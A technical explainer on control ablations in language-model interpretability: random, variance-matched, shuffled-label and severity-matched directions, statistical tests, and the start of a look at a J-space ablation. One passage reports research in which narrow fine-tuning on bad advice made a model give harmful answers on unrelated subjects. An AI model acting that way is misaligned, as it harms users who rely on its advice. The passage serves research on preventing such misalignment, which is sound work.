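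One possible obstacle is the order of the layers that store the facts. A model that answers directly has to look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second, or it finds the bridge too late to use it. Balesni and colleagues tried to remove this obstacle by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the middle ones, but accuracy stayed at or near chance, so order cannot be the whole problem. They suspect that the representation a model learns for producing "Hay" as an answer is unsuitable for looking up facts about Hay.

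The order of lookups could still matter in an ablation experiment. Suppose removing a direction delays the first lookup, so the model identifies a film's director at layer 25 instead of layer 15. It would still answer a question about the director, because enough layers remain to produce the name. But if the layers that retrieve a director's country came before layer 25, the chain would fail. The multi-step score would then fall below the product of the step scores, and the chain would fail the question-by-question test, even though the direction had no special role in chaining.

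An ablated model that keeps wrongly answering with the bridge has probably completed the first step and gone no further, though nonspecific disturbance can contribute to such errors. Yavuz selected 12 neurons per chain and replaced their values with those from the first-hop question. In 26 of 32 cases across the three models, the answer then began with the bridge, which never happened with random neurons. But values from an unrelated chain also cut the right answer's lead over the bridge by 85 to 92%, with wide uncertainty, so part of the effect was disruption that didn't depend on the particular bridge.

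### Answers that skip the middle step

A model can sometimes answer without using the bridge, either by recalling a direct association between the first and last items or by guessing a likely answer from part of the question. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model used these shortcuts alongside genuine two-hop reasoning.

Such shortcuts can hide damage to chaining or make it appear where there is none. If the ablation weakens the direct association, the model will fail the two-hop question while still answering both component questions. The question-by-question test treats this pattern as damage to chaining, so the test works only after the researcher has removed questions with shortcuts.

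Leaving out part of a question can show whether a model needs all of it to answer. Balesni and colleagues, following earlier work, asked partial questions that omitted either the first item or the first relationship. For example, a question about the spouse of a song's performer becomes "Who is the spouse of the performer?" when the song is omitted. A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" does not need the full question. This check detects guesses from partial questions, but not memorised answers to the complete question.

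Invented facts are a better safeguard against memorisation. Llama 3 8B could not have memorised a link between a fictional person and the creator of that person's favourite programming language, so its above-chance score shows that it can combine facts internally. A researcher could ablate the model on the two-hop questions it gets right, but at 20% accuracy they would need to write about five questions to get one they could use. Training on new facts may also shift the target direction, so the researcher should estimate it again afterwards.

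### Errors that spread and errors that disappear

The formula pᵏ assumes that the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, the step scores give only a range for the share of chains left intact. If each of four steps fails on 10% of the questions, that share is 90% if all the failures occur on the same questions and 60% if they all occur on different ones. The 66% in the running example lies within this range. A score below 60% would mean that the failures of individual steps, as measured separately, cannot account for all the damage.

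Failures probably overlap somewhat, because an obscure film tends to have an obscure director. Overlap raises the multi-step score above the product and can hide real damage to chaining. The question-by-question test avoids this problem because it checks which facts the model lost.

When a model writes out its steps, an early error can cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) first assumes that each step succeeds independently with probability p. The longest task a model completes with success rate s then has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a success rate of 50%, this is about 17 steps when p is 0.96 and about 7 when p is 0.90. The paper then shows that real models depart from this formula.

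Their task required almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, and on each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If it had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, 86% of its runs would have had no mistakes by that point.

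To find out why, Sinha and his co-authors replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering.

An ablation that slightly raises the error rate could cause further errors in later steps and push the score below pᵏ without damaging any mechanism for chaining. To prevent this, the researcher can give the ablated model a correct record of the earlier steps and score only the next one. If accuracy on each step then matches accuracy on isolated questions, the drop below pᵏ in the original experiment came from accumulated mistakes.

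Redundancy has the opposite effect. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) examined mathematical solutions that averaged between 68 and 191 sentences, depending on the model and the problem set. They altered one sentence at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler of the same length, paraphrasing it, or replacing its activations with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model reached the right answer. They conclude that the model can recover what it needs from the other sentences.

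The number of sentences is therefore a poor value for k. The same study found that a small share of the sentences was often enough. On average, its best method kept only 18 to 31% of the text up to the point where the model could already answer. Setting k to the number of sentences would treat every sentence as necessary, so a solution of 100 sentences, each with a 99% chance of being right, would have only a 37% chance of success.

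This redundancy may protect a model less from directional ablation than from a change to one sentence. Nikankin and colleagues left the other sentences intact, whereas ablating a direction at every token weakens every copy of the information at once.

When a model answers directly, the number of steps in the question may not match the number it takes internally. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small transformer that performs a fixed number of internal steps before answering. Each step of the task multiplies the current number by a new one, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. On two-step and three-step problems, they could read the intermediate results from the model's activations. On problems with four or more steps, they could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results.

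They argue that the arithmetic made this possible. For example, multiplying 3, 8 or 13 by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 always gives 30, so most information about the earlier steps is no longer needed. When they divided by a prime number instead, information was rarely lost this way. The model's accuracy then dropped, and its intermediate results became harder to read or disappeared.

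The intact model's scores can give a better exponent than the nominal number of steps. This effective number of steps is ln(M)/ln(p), where M is the multi-step score. In the running example it is 4.0 before the ablation and 3.9 after it, which is consistent with uniform damage to four steps. If the intact model had instead scored 92% on the four-step task, its effective number of steps would have been about 2. Uniform damage would then have lowered its score to 81%, so a score of 66% would need another explanation.

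### Longer text and more ablated tokens

Researchers often apply an ablation at every token position, so a longer prompt or answer gives it more opportunities to do damage. Suppose each token of an ablated model's answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fatal error. A two-token answer will avoid a fatal error 99.8% of the time and a 200-token answer only 82% of the time, even if both tasks take the same number of steps.

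The simplest control is to lengthen the one-step questions with irrelevant text until they have as many tokens as the multi-step questions. If the ablation harms the padded questions much more than the short ones, length is at least part of the explanation. The content of the padding also matters. When Balesni and colleagues placed extra sentences between two linked facts in training documents, details about the same people made little difference, but facts about three other couples lowered two-hop accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance. Although this was a training experiment, it suggests that padding with competing facts could make a one-step question harder as well as longer.

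A list of unlinked questions controls for both length and number of operations. The researcher might ask for the capitals of France, Kenya, Peru and Japan, and count the response as correct only if all four are right. The ablated model in the running example should score about 66% on such lists. If it did, but scored only 45% on equally long chains that the intact model had answered as well as the lists, the links between steps would be a plausible cause of the lower score. The list requires more words of output than the chain, but that would tend to increase the damage to performance on the list and make the test more conservative.

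Another option is to ablate the same number of positions in both tasks. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so the number of altered positions did not depend on the prompt's length. However, a model may find the bridge before that token. In the question "Who is the spouse of the singer of the song Imagine?", it could identify the singer at the end of the song's title. Liang and Pan provide direct evidence that position matters. After corrupting an early input, they rescued many answers by restoring the correct activations at the first internal steps, but none by restoring them at later steps.

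If ablating a direction at the last token does no harm, the model may have already used that direction at another position. The researcher can instead ablate it at two positions in every prompt, the end of the first item's description and the end of the question. Padded one-step prompts have a position corresponding to the first.

The researcher can also give the model the same problem twice, once with an instruction to answer immediately and once with an instruction to write out the steps. Only the second version lets the model read its intermediate results from its own text, and the explanations predict different outcomes for this comparison.

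| Effect of the ablation | Answered directly | Answered with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupts unstated intermediate results | large loss | small loss |
| Makes recall of each fact less reliable | moderate loss | moderate loss |
| Does a little damage at every token | small loss | large loss |

Gurnee and colleagues include such a comparison in their J-space study. The comparison works only for questions that the intact model answers both ways, and only if the model follows the instruction to answer directly. Balesni and colleagues checked that direct answers from their open models did not contain the bridge. In their tests of existing commercial and open models, they left out reasoning models because it is not always possible to stop them from working through the steps first.

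Direct answers also tend to be harder for the intact model, so a larger loss on them could reflect smaller margins. Matching questions by margin helps with this too, if the researcher measures the margin in the written version just before the model gives its final answer.

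## Control ablations: random, matched and equally damaging directions

Removing almost anything from a model does some damage, so the damage from ablating a target direction means little until it is compared with the damage from ablating something else. Each type of control tests a different rival explanation for the damage. The table lists the main controls, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What it shares with the target ablation | Explanation it can rule out |
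|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random direction | Number of dimensions | Any edit disrupts the model |
| Random direction, change of equal size | Length of the change | Any change this large does the same harm |
| Direction of equal variance, or a leading principal component | Amount of activity removed | Any busy direction would do |
| Other features from a learned dictionary | Built from the model's own features | Any feature would do |
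| Direction rebuilt from shuffled labels | Prompts and fitting method | The method finds harmful directions whatever the labels |
| Direction for length or difficulty | A real difference between prompts | That particular confound |
| Ablation of equal severity | Damage to ordinary text | General damage |

### How little a random direction removes

To draw an isotropic random direction, a researcher samples one number independently from a standard normal distribution for each dimension of the residual stream, then scales the resulting vector to length one. This makes every direction equally likely.

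The amount it removes follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Take any d perpendicular unit vectors. The squared components of an activation h along them add up to |h|², and a random direction u has no tendency towards any one of them, so on average

(u·h)² = |h|²/d.

With d = 4,096, ablating a random direction removes an average of 0.024% of an activation's squared length. This average holds even if the activations lie mostly along a few axes, because the random direction is equally likely to point any way. Only about one draw in twenty removes more than four times the average, which is about 0.1%.

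Suppose the target direction in the running example carries 4% of the activation's squared length. Ablating it then removes about 164 times as much squared length as ablating the random direction. The target ablation moves the activation by 20% of its length and the random one by 1.6%, a ratio of about 13. If general damage grew in proportion to distance, the random ablation should cause a loss of about 1.5 points on the four-step task, compared with 19 for the target. If it grew with squared distance, the loss should be about 0.1 points. The observed loss of no more than 1 point is therefore close to what we would expect even if the target direction had no special role.

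*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) fitted a direction to annotators' scores in each of five sets of representations. The fitted directions accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the total variance, while the average for random directions ranged from 0.049% to 0.259% across the sets. Each fitted direction accounted for more variance than any of the 500 random directions drawn for comparison.

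Ablating a random direction can still change a model's output. When *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed a random direction at all 80 layers, the wording changed in 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other. The number of answers that showed the behaviour under study fell only from 21 to 19 in one half and did not change in the other. The paper takes the changed wording as evidence that the control was not inert. Even a tiny disturbance can pass this test, because it can change one close choice between words, after which the rest of the answer differs.

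Some outcomes change so easily that removing a random direction alters them almost as often as removing the chosen one. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) switched off attention heads until a model's storytelling resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury. The researchers then tried to reverse 54 of these lesions by removing the direction associated with the relevant type of aphasia. After the removal, a classifier no longer assigned the targeted label in 53 cases, but removing any one of three random directions had the same effect in 50 or 51. In addition, 52 of the 53 answers "restored" by removing the aphasia direction were scrambled text, so one kind of failure had replaced another. The label's disappearance alone is therefore weak evidence that the direction carried the impairment or that removing it repaired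 the model.

### Matching the number of dimensions

When researchers ablate a subspace, they often compare it with a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions. This controls for the number of dimensions removed but not for how much the model uses them.

Training a model on narrow bad advice, such as reckless medical tips, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. Nadaf gave the model identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in its activations to define a "persona" subspace. Removing that subspace throughout the later training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank, using the same operation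 at the same layers, left the rate at 27.5%.

The residual stream of this model has 5,120 dimensions, so eight random ones carry only 0.16% of its squared length on average. Nadaf says that the control does not match the persona subspace's share of the residual stream, and that no usage-matched control was run. The result shows that removing an arbitrary few dimensions is not enough to prevent misalignment, but removing another heavily used subspace might also prevent it.

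A second control tested whether removing the persona subspace worked by disrupting ordinary assistant behaviour. The subspace overlapped with a direction associated with the model's role as an assistant, at an average cosine of 0.565. Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, and the rate of misaligned answers was again 0.0%. But the ablation also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, with adherence falling from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf measured adherence on the same alignment scale as the main result, so the fall is not independent evidence of general damage, but it does mean that nobody has shown the ablation to be selective.

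### Matching the size of the change

Adding a vector to the activations and removing a component from them need different controls, though researchers often describe both controls as "a random direction". Adding a random vector of the same length as the target vector moves the activation by the same distance. Removing a random direction removes only the activation's component along it, which is usually very small. Finding no effect from adding a random vector is therefore stronger evidence that the target direction matters than finding no effect from removing a random direction.

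*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compares a corrective change to a model's activation with random changes of the same length, using 72 prompts on which the model failed after an alteration to the text. Moving the activation halfway towards the one from the unaltered version raised the right answer's margin by 2.153 and rescued 51.4% of the failures. Random steps of the same length raised the margin by 0.013 and rescued 2.78%. Random steps at right angles to the correction rescued 1.56%. The size of the step alone therefore does not explain the rescue.

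An ablation can have an equal-sized control too. If the target component at some token is a = u·h, the experimenter leaves that component in place and subtracts a times a random unit vector r:

h′ = h − ar.

At each token, this control changes h by a vector of the same length as the target ablation does, but it has a different effect on the length of h. In the running example, removing the target component cuts the squared length of h to 96% of its original value, whereas subtracting a vector at right angles to h raises it to 104%. The control also adds noise without deleting any information. A researcher can separate these effects by moving the target component onto the random direction, which deletes the information and keeps the length almost the same.

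In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used equal-sized controls to test claims about privacy. They trained three models on invented medical records that included names, patient numbers, telephone numbers and email addresses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. For each combination of model, layer and type of data, they chose the dictionary feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the memorised information, and tested it on different records. They suppressed the feature by subtracting twice its contribution, which reverses that contribution instead of removing it.

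Seventeen of 36 combinations looked successful when judged only by the fall in log-probability. Only one passed when the researchers also required the intervention to have at least five times the effect of an equal-sized random change and to push the private data well down the model's ranking of possible outputs. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the random change reduced the log-probability of names by 7.52, while intervening on the chosen feature reduced it by only 2.81. Removing the component along a random direction is a weak control, but a random change as large as the target's can do great damage.

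### Directions with equal variance

On natural text, residual stream activations vary strongly along some axes and hardly at all along most others. An isotropic random direction mixes thousands of these axes, most of which have little variance. A fair control for a high-variance direction should therefore also have high variance.

Principal component analysis ranks perpendicular axes by how much the activations vary along them. With these axes, a researcher can build any number of controls that carry a chosen share of the variance. Suppose a random direction among the leading components carries 10% of the variance and another, drawn from the remaining components, carries 0.01%. Components do not vary together, so a mixture with weights √w and √(1 − w) carries

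w × 10% + (1 − w) × 0.01%.

Setting w to 0.4 gives a control with 4% of the variance. This matches the target direction in the running example, if the 4% given there refers to variance. Repeating the two random draws gives another control with the same share.

Mean ablation removes deviations from the average, so the control should match the target direction's variance. Setting the component to zero also removes the average, so the control should match squared length instead. The match should hold on each task separately. If the target direction carries 6% of the variance on multi-step prompts and 2% on one-step prompts, a control that carries 4% on both has the right average but cannot test whether the unequal removal caused the unequal harm.

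Leading principal components are a rougher version of the same control. Ablating them shows the effect of removing the highest-variance directions in the residual stream, but these directions may carry information that every task needs, such as word position, so ablating them could damage the model far more than ablating the target does. They may also overlap with the target, so the cosine between each control and the target is worth reporting.

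### Other features from the same dictionary

A direction can carry a lot of variance and still be an arbitrary mixture, so Lee, Lee and colleagues added a stricter control. They kept the size and position of each change but pointed it along a different feature chosen at random from the same dictionary, and repeated this for 20 features. The table shows the change in the log-probability of memorised names.

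| Model and layer | Chosen feature | Random direction, equal size | Other features with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −2.81 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 |

The layer 8 result shows why the stricter control is needed. Most other features of the same size had a larger effect than the chosen feature. The random direction alone would have suggested that the chosen feature was specific to names, because the feature's effect was more than twice as large. The chosen feature stood out against both controls only at layer 16. That was also the only layer at which the model kept its general ability, with scores on three benchmarks changing by at most one point. Two of the other interventions lowered the models' scores by 12 to 34 points.

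These dictionary controls are flawed stand-ins for ablation because the researchers subtracted each control feature at tokens where the chosen feature was active, even if the control feature was inactive there. Subtracting an inactive feature can push the activation into an unnatural state instead of removing something the model was using.

In their main controls, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed only features that were active. They compared a model's activations when it answered a question directly and when it answered after written reasoning. They then removed the dictionary features active in both cases from the direct-answer activation and measured the fall in the answer's probability. One control removed the same number of features, chosen from those active only in the direct answer. Another chose from the same set but also matched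 the length of the vector removed. Both controls had effects close to zero across five models and four sets of questions, while removing the shared features had a large effect.

In the study's remaining comparison, removing the same number of features, chosen only because they were the most strongly active, did slightly more harm than removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that reuse in the written reasoning matters about as much as strength of activation. But if the shared features are mostly the strongest ones, the two sets are nearly the same, and the comparison cannot distinguish the effect of reuse from that of strength. Matching on length is the better test, provided the remaining features are strong enough to allow a close match. Similarly, if the target direction carries more variance than any other in the model, no single direction can serve as a matched control.

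### Directions rebuilt from shuffled labels

Fitting a direction to two sets of prompts favours some directions over others, even if the difference between the sets is meaningless. Shuffling the labels and fitting again shows which directions the method produces when the labels carry no information. If the method takes a difference of means, these directions tend to lie along high-variance axes, because the means of two random groups differ most along those axes.

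*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* used a direction fitted to shuffled scores as a control. Removing it barely affected a probe for the real scores, while removing the direction fitted to the real scores made the probe's accuracy collapse. Because the outcome was probe accuracy, the result concerns what information the activations contained, not how the model used it.

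Directions built from shuffled labels can resemble the target far more than expected. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this resemblance for a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. The researchers built the direction by averaging the differences in activation within pairs of contrasting examples. To shuffle the labels, they randomly reversed the signs of these differences and averaged again. They then added the target and 960 control directions to the model's activations, each scaled so that all disturbed neutral text about equally. The target raised the preference for the desired answers by 4.23.

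| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Draws with a larger effect than the target | Spread of cosine with target (standard deviation) | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the leading eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The four shuffled directions that beat the target had cosines with it of between 0.80 and 0.93. They were strong because they were nearly the same direction. Suppose every pair's difference lies mostly along one line. Reversing some of the signs makes the average shorter, but it still lies mostly along that line, and scaling it to length one restores the resemblance. Luo and colleagues estimate the spread of the cosines as

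A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|),

where dᵢ is the difference within pair i, u is the target direction, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them does not cure the problem. For this direction A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. In simulations with 21 sets of stored activations from two related model series, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

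The problem is worse for ablation because removing u and removing −u are the same operation, whereas adding them has different effects. A shuffled direction with a cosine of −0.9 is therefore as close to the target as one with a cosine of 0.9. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so about half rather than a quarter of the shuffled directions in this experiment would overlap with the target by 0.5 or more if used for ablation.

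If ablating the target direction has no larger effect than ablating shuffled-label directions, the shuffled directions may contain much of the target. An experimenter can report each shuffled direction's cosine similarity with the target alongside its effect, or remove the target component from each shuffled direction before ablating it. Removing the component changes the question from whether the labels matter to whether the target has a larger effect than other directions the method might have found.

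Shuffling the labels also doesn't control for confounds that correlate with them, such as prompt length. A target direction that encoded only length would still cause more selective damage than every shuffled direction. To test for this, a researcher can fit one direction that separates long from short one-step prompts and another that separates hard from easy one-step prompts, then ablate each. If the length direction harms the multi-step task as selectively as the target does, chaining is no longer the best explanation.

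Nadaf compared the persona subspace with subspaces for writing style and topic, built from equally varied contrasts. The persona subspace's overlap with style was 0.182, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and random subspaces score about 0.0016. It was therefore mostly distinct from style, though not independent of it. Removing the style subspace in the same way would have shown whether the distinction mattered to behaviour.

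### Equal damage to ordinary text

Two changes of the same length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. Nadaf found that the model's prediction loss curved about seven times as strongly along a persona subspace of the weights as along a random subspace of the same rank, so equal steps in the two would do different amounts of damage. The most direct way to test whether general damage explains an ablation's effect is to compare it with a control that does as much general damage.

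A common measure of severity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's next-token probabilities p and the ablated model's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q),

summed over the vocabulary and averaged over positions in neutral text. It is zero if the ablation changes nothing. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each direction until this divergence lay between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, using prompts that played no part in the main test. They never looked at the behaviour scores while choosing the strengths.

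For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, as their derivation shows. Half the strength therefore does about a quarter of the damage on this measure. An ablation has an adjustable strength if it removes only a fraction α of the component:

h′ = h − α(u·(h − μ))u,

where μ is the average activation, as in mean ablation. If removing the target completely shifts neutral text by 0.08 nats and a control shifts it by 0.02, the researcher can set α to about 0.5 for the target and compare the two at 0.02. Measuring the shift again at the new strength checks whether the quadratic rule holds.

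To strengthen the control, it is better to remove more dimensions than to raise α above 1, which reverses the component instead of removing more. In the running example, a random subspace of 164 dimensions would remove as much squared length as the target, but matching the target's damage to neutral text might take more or fewer dimensions.

Comparing directions at several ablation strengths is more informative than comparing them at one. The table extends the running example with invented results. "Extra loss" is the loss on the four-step task minus the loss on the one-step task, in percentage points.

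| Share of target component removed | Shift on neutral text (nats) | Extra loss, target | Extra loss, matched controls: case A | Extra loss, matched controls: case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.045 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 13 | 12 | 2 |

In case A, other ablations that disturb the model equally have nearly the same selective effect, so general damage explains the result. In case B, ablating the target harms the four-step task in a way that equally disruptive ablations do not, so general damage is a poor explanation, although length or a particular kind of knowledge might still account for the difference. The scale used for the losses matters less if some controls leave the same one-step score as the target, because the four-step scores can then be compared directly.

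*SteerCheck* matched its isotropic controls for severity by adjusting their strengths to disturb neutral text equally. The controls then produced 26.5% of the target's effect on average, which made them a more meaningful test than controls with almost no effect. The target still had a larger effect than all 320 of them. But among all the controls, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the target had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Beating the isotropic controls therefore showed that the target was better than unrelated directions, but not that it was the only direction that mattered.

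The choice of neutral text can bias the match. If the text requires multi-step inference, ablating a real chaining direction will damage performance on it more, so the experimenter will choose harsher controls and the test will be too strict. If the text contains questions from the tasks, the severity measure will partly duplicate the result it is supposed to check.

Saldaña Ulloa met a version of that last problem when comparing damage to reading and writing in small language models. Three indices of selective damage had already failed because they mostly tracked the total size of the lesion, although one of them used components of similar severity for comparison. Saldaña Ulloa then found correlations of 0.22 to 0.48 between the two kinds of damage among lesions of equal severity. But both scores included the log-probability of the correct word, a. The reading score was a − b, where b is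 the log-probability of a competitor, and the writing score was a − c, where c is that of the model's top choice. Changes in a alone accounted for 57% of the variation in reading damage and 96% of the variation in writing damage. Removing the shared term left a correlation of only 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew this measure as well as the three indices.

One-step and multi-step scores can share a term in the same way. If both tasks have the answer "8", an ablation that lowers the probability of "8" everywhere will harm performance on both, and the two drops will be correlated for a reason unrelated to how the model finds the answer. Matching severity on neutral text would not remove this effect, because that text may rarely contain an "8".

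### One difference, many directions

A claim of selectivity concerns the difference between two losses, so that difference is the quantity to test. For each ablation, let

D = loss on the multi-step task − loss on the one-step task.

In the running example, D is 13 points for the target. To judge whether that is unusual, the researcher computes D for N control directions with the same questions and scoring. If k of them have a D at least as large as the target's, the p-value is

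p = (k + 1)/(N + 1).

The target itself is counted in both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value because, if it were just another draw from the same family as the N control directions, it would be equally likely to hold any rank among the N + 1 directions. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(N + 1), which is 0.5 with one control direction, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99.

Several of the studies above provide little or no evidence about how much the effects of random directions vary. Nadaf drew one random subspace and notes that the reported intervals cover variation between prompts, not between draws. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a direction linked to declining to answer with random directions, which showed no clear trend as their strength increased, but this control rests on a single generation run. The 20 dictionary features used by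 Lee, Lee and colleagues allow a p-value of 1/21 (0.048) in the successful case at layer 16 of Llama, and 15/21 (0.71) in the case at layer 8, where 14 of the 20 did more harm than the chosen feature.

A p-value at its minimum gives little information about the size of an effect. Saldaña Ulloa compared the most important copying head in each of several models with 24 randomly chosen heads. In three models, p was 0.04, the lowest value possible with 24 controls, although the effects were 9.6, 4.3 and 2.1 standard deviations above the control average.

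Testing against several families of control requires more draws. Luo and colleagues wanted their direction to beat all three families at the 1% level after the Holm correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. They first planned 100 draws per family, but the smallest possible corrected p-value would then have been 3/101, or about 0.03, so no direction could have passed. With 320 draws, the isotropic and principal-component comparisons passed with corrected p-values of 3/321, or 0.0093, but the comparison with shuffled directions failed at 5/321, or 0.0156.

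Sampling more control directions does not fix a weak choice of control. Beating all of 9,999 isotropic directions gives p = 0.0001 against the hypothesis that the target is an arbitrary direction, but that hypothesis was already implausible because the researcher chose the target for separating two sets of prompts. A result of p = 0.05 against 19 directions matched to the target on variance and severity would often be more informative.

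The researcher should also select results for the controls in the same way as for the target. If the researcher tried the target at ten layers and reported the largest D, each control should also be tried at those ten layers and its largest D reported. Otherwise the comparison favors the target, because it uses the target's largest D out of ten but only a single, typical D for each control.

### False positives from separate tests and few controls

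Researchers sometimes test each task separately, find a significant loss on the multi-step task but not on the one-step task, and report a dissociation. Suppose an ablation harms both tasks equally, and each test independently has a 50% chance of detecting the harm. A quarter of such experiments will show the expected pattern, and another quarter will show the reverse. Researchers therefore have to test D directly.

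John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite, who developed statistical methods for studies of single patients, tested informal rules of this sort in simulations in 2005. Neuropsychologists usually compared a patient with a small group of healthy people, and many treated the group's mean and standard deviation as exact. In the simulations, this produced too many false findings of impairment and of differences between tasks. An ablation study has the same problem if it treats the mean and standard deviation from five random directions as exact.

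Suppose the D values of control directions follow a bell curve, and a researcher calls the target selective if its D lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average of five controls. If the researcher knew the true average and standard deviation, the false-positive rate would be 5%. With estimates from five controls, it is about 10%. The correct procedure divides the target's distance from the average by

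s√(1 + 1/N),

where s is the controls' standard deviation, and compares the result with a t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. For five controls, the threshold rises from 1.645 to about 2.3 standard deviations.

Even this correction assumes a bell curve, which is doubtful for ablations, given the extreme outliers that Saldaña Ulloa found in GPT-2. A handful of controls will usually miss such outliers and make the normal range of damage look too narrow. The rank-based p-value doesn't assume a bell curve, which is another reason to use many directions.

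### Resampling the questions

Results also vary by chance with the choice of questions, so testing twenty thousand control directions on the same fifty questions cannot show that a result would hold on new ones.

The usual method is the bootstrap. The researcher randomly draws questions from the original set, with repetition allowed, to make a new set of the same size, then computes the target's D minus the average D of the controls. Repeating this several thousand times gives an interval for the difference. If the running example has 200 questions per task and the ablation never turns a wrong answer right, the 95% interval for the target's D of 13 points is roughly 7 to 19. With 50 questions per task, it is about 0 to 26. These intervals don't account for variation in the controls.

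Questions that share a template or a subject are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole groups of them. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* grouped them by item and found that its corrections raised the margin by 2.14 more than random steps of equal size, with an interval of 1.73 to 2.59. The choice of group can change whether a result is significant. In another of Nadaf's experiments, which prevented training from changing certain weights, the effect's p-value was 0.033 when each test item counted separately and 0.052 when items from the same prompt counted as one.

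That experiment also shows that an interval excluding zero is not enough to establish that an effect is specific to the chosen weights. Constraining the persona weights lowered the measure of misalignment by 0.541, but equally constraining random weights lowered it by 0.149, also with an interval that excluded zero. Some of the effect therefore came from constraining any weights at all. Saldaña Ulloa found the same limitation in tests of single components. Resampling the items showed that ablating many ordinary components did some damage, but it did not show that any of them was unusual.

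If the target fails to beat its controls, the test may be too weak to detect a real effect. A positive control can check this. Luo and colleagues applied their criteria to a direction for switching from English to French, where they expected a strong and specific effect, and it passed in both models they tried. For a reasoning experiment, the researcher could ablate a direction already known to carry the labels 1 and 2, then compare performance on a task that uses those labels with performance on one that uses A and B. If the procedure cannot detect that difference, its failure to find a chaining direction is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

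## A single dissociation examined: Anthropic's J-space ablation

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that deleting the J-space from Claude Sonnet 4.5 destroyed its ability to answer two-step questions but barely affected many of its other abilities. This is a single dissociation, so the usual rival explanations all apply. The paper also reports experiments that swap one concept for another instead of deleting it, which provide a different kind of evidence.

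### From a word to a direction

The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. A Jacobian is a table of how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed it between a given layer and the end of the network, then averaged over 1,000 prompts. Let J be this average and w the vector that the model's last matrix uses to score a token. The token's direction is then

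d = Jᵀw / |Jᵀw|,

as Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, put it when they rebuilt the method for other models. Pushing the residual stream along d makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token at some later point. The direction for "spider" can therefore be active in a prompt where the model never says "spider".

This method of choosing directions doesn't contrast multi-step with one-step prompts, so the directions can't have picked up the greater length or difficulty of the multi-step prompts. But it favours directions that lead to words, so ablating them might harm any task in which the model has to come up with words, whether or not the task involves reasoning.

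### Removing the ten most active vectors

The researchers projected the ten most active J-lens vectors out of the residual stream at each token, over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely output tokens, which prevents the ablation from simply blocking the answer. They tested three ablation strengths.

Related words have overlapping vectors, so an experimenter has to remove the ten vectors together. Suppose two vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.6, and the residual stream equals the first. Subtracting the stream's component along each vector separately would remove the first vector entirely but also subtract 0.6 times the second, leaving a stream that points away from the second word. In their own version, Wang and Reid avoid this by replacing the ten vectors with perpendicular ones that span the same space.

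Because directions overlap, sparing a likely output also doesn't fully protect it. In Ouro, a small model that Wang and Reid studied, the directions for different months had a cosine of 0.67. Removing the "March" direction from such a model would cut the signal along "April" by 45%, even if the procedure spared "April".

### Which tasks survived

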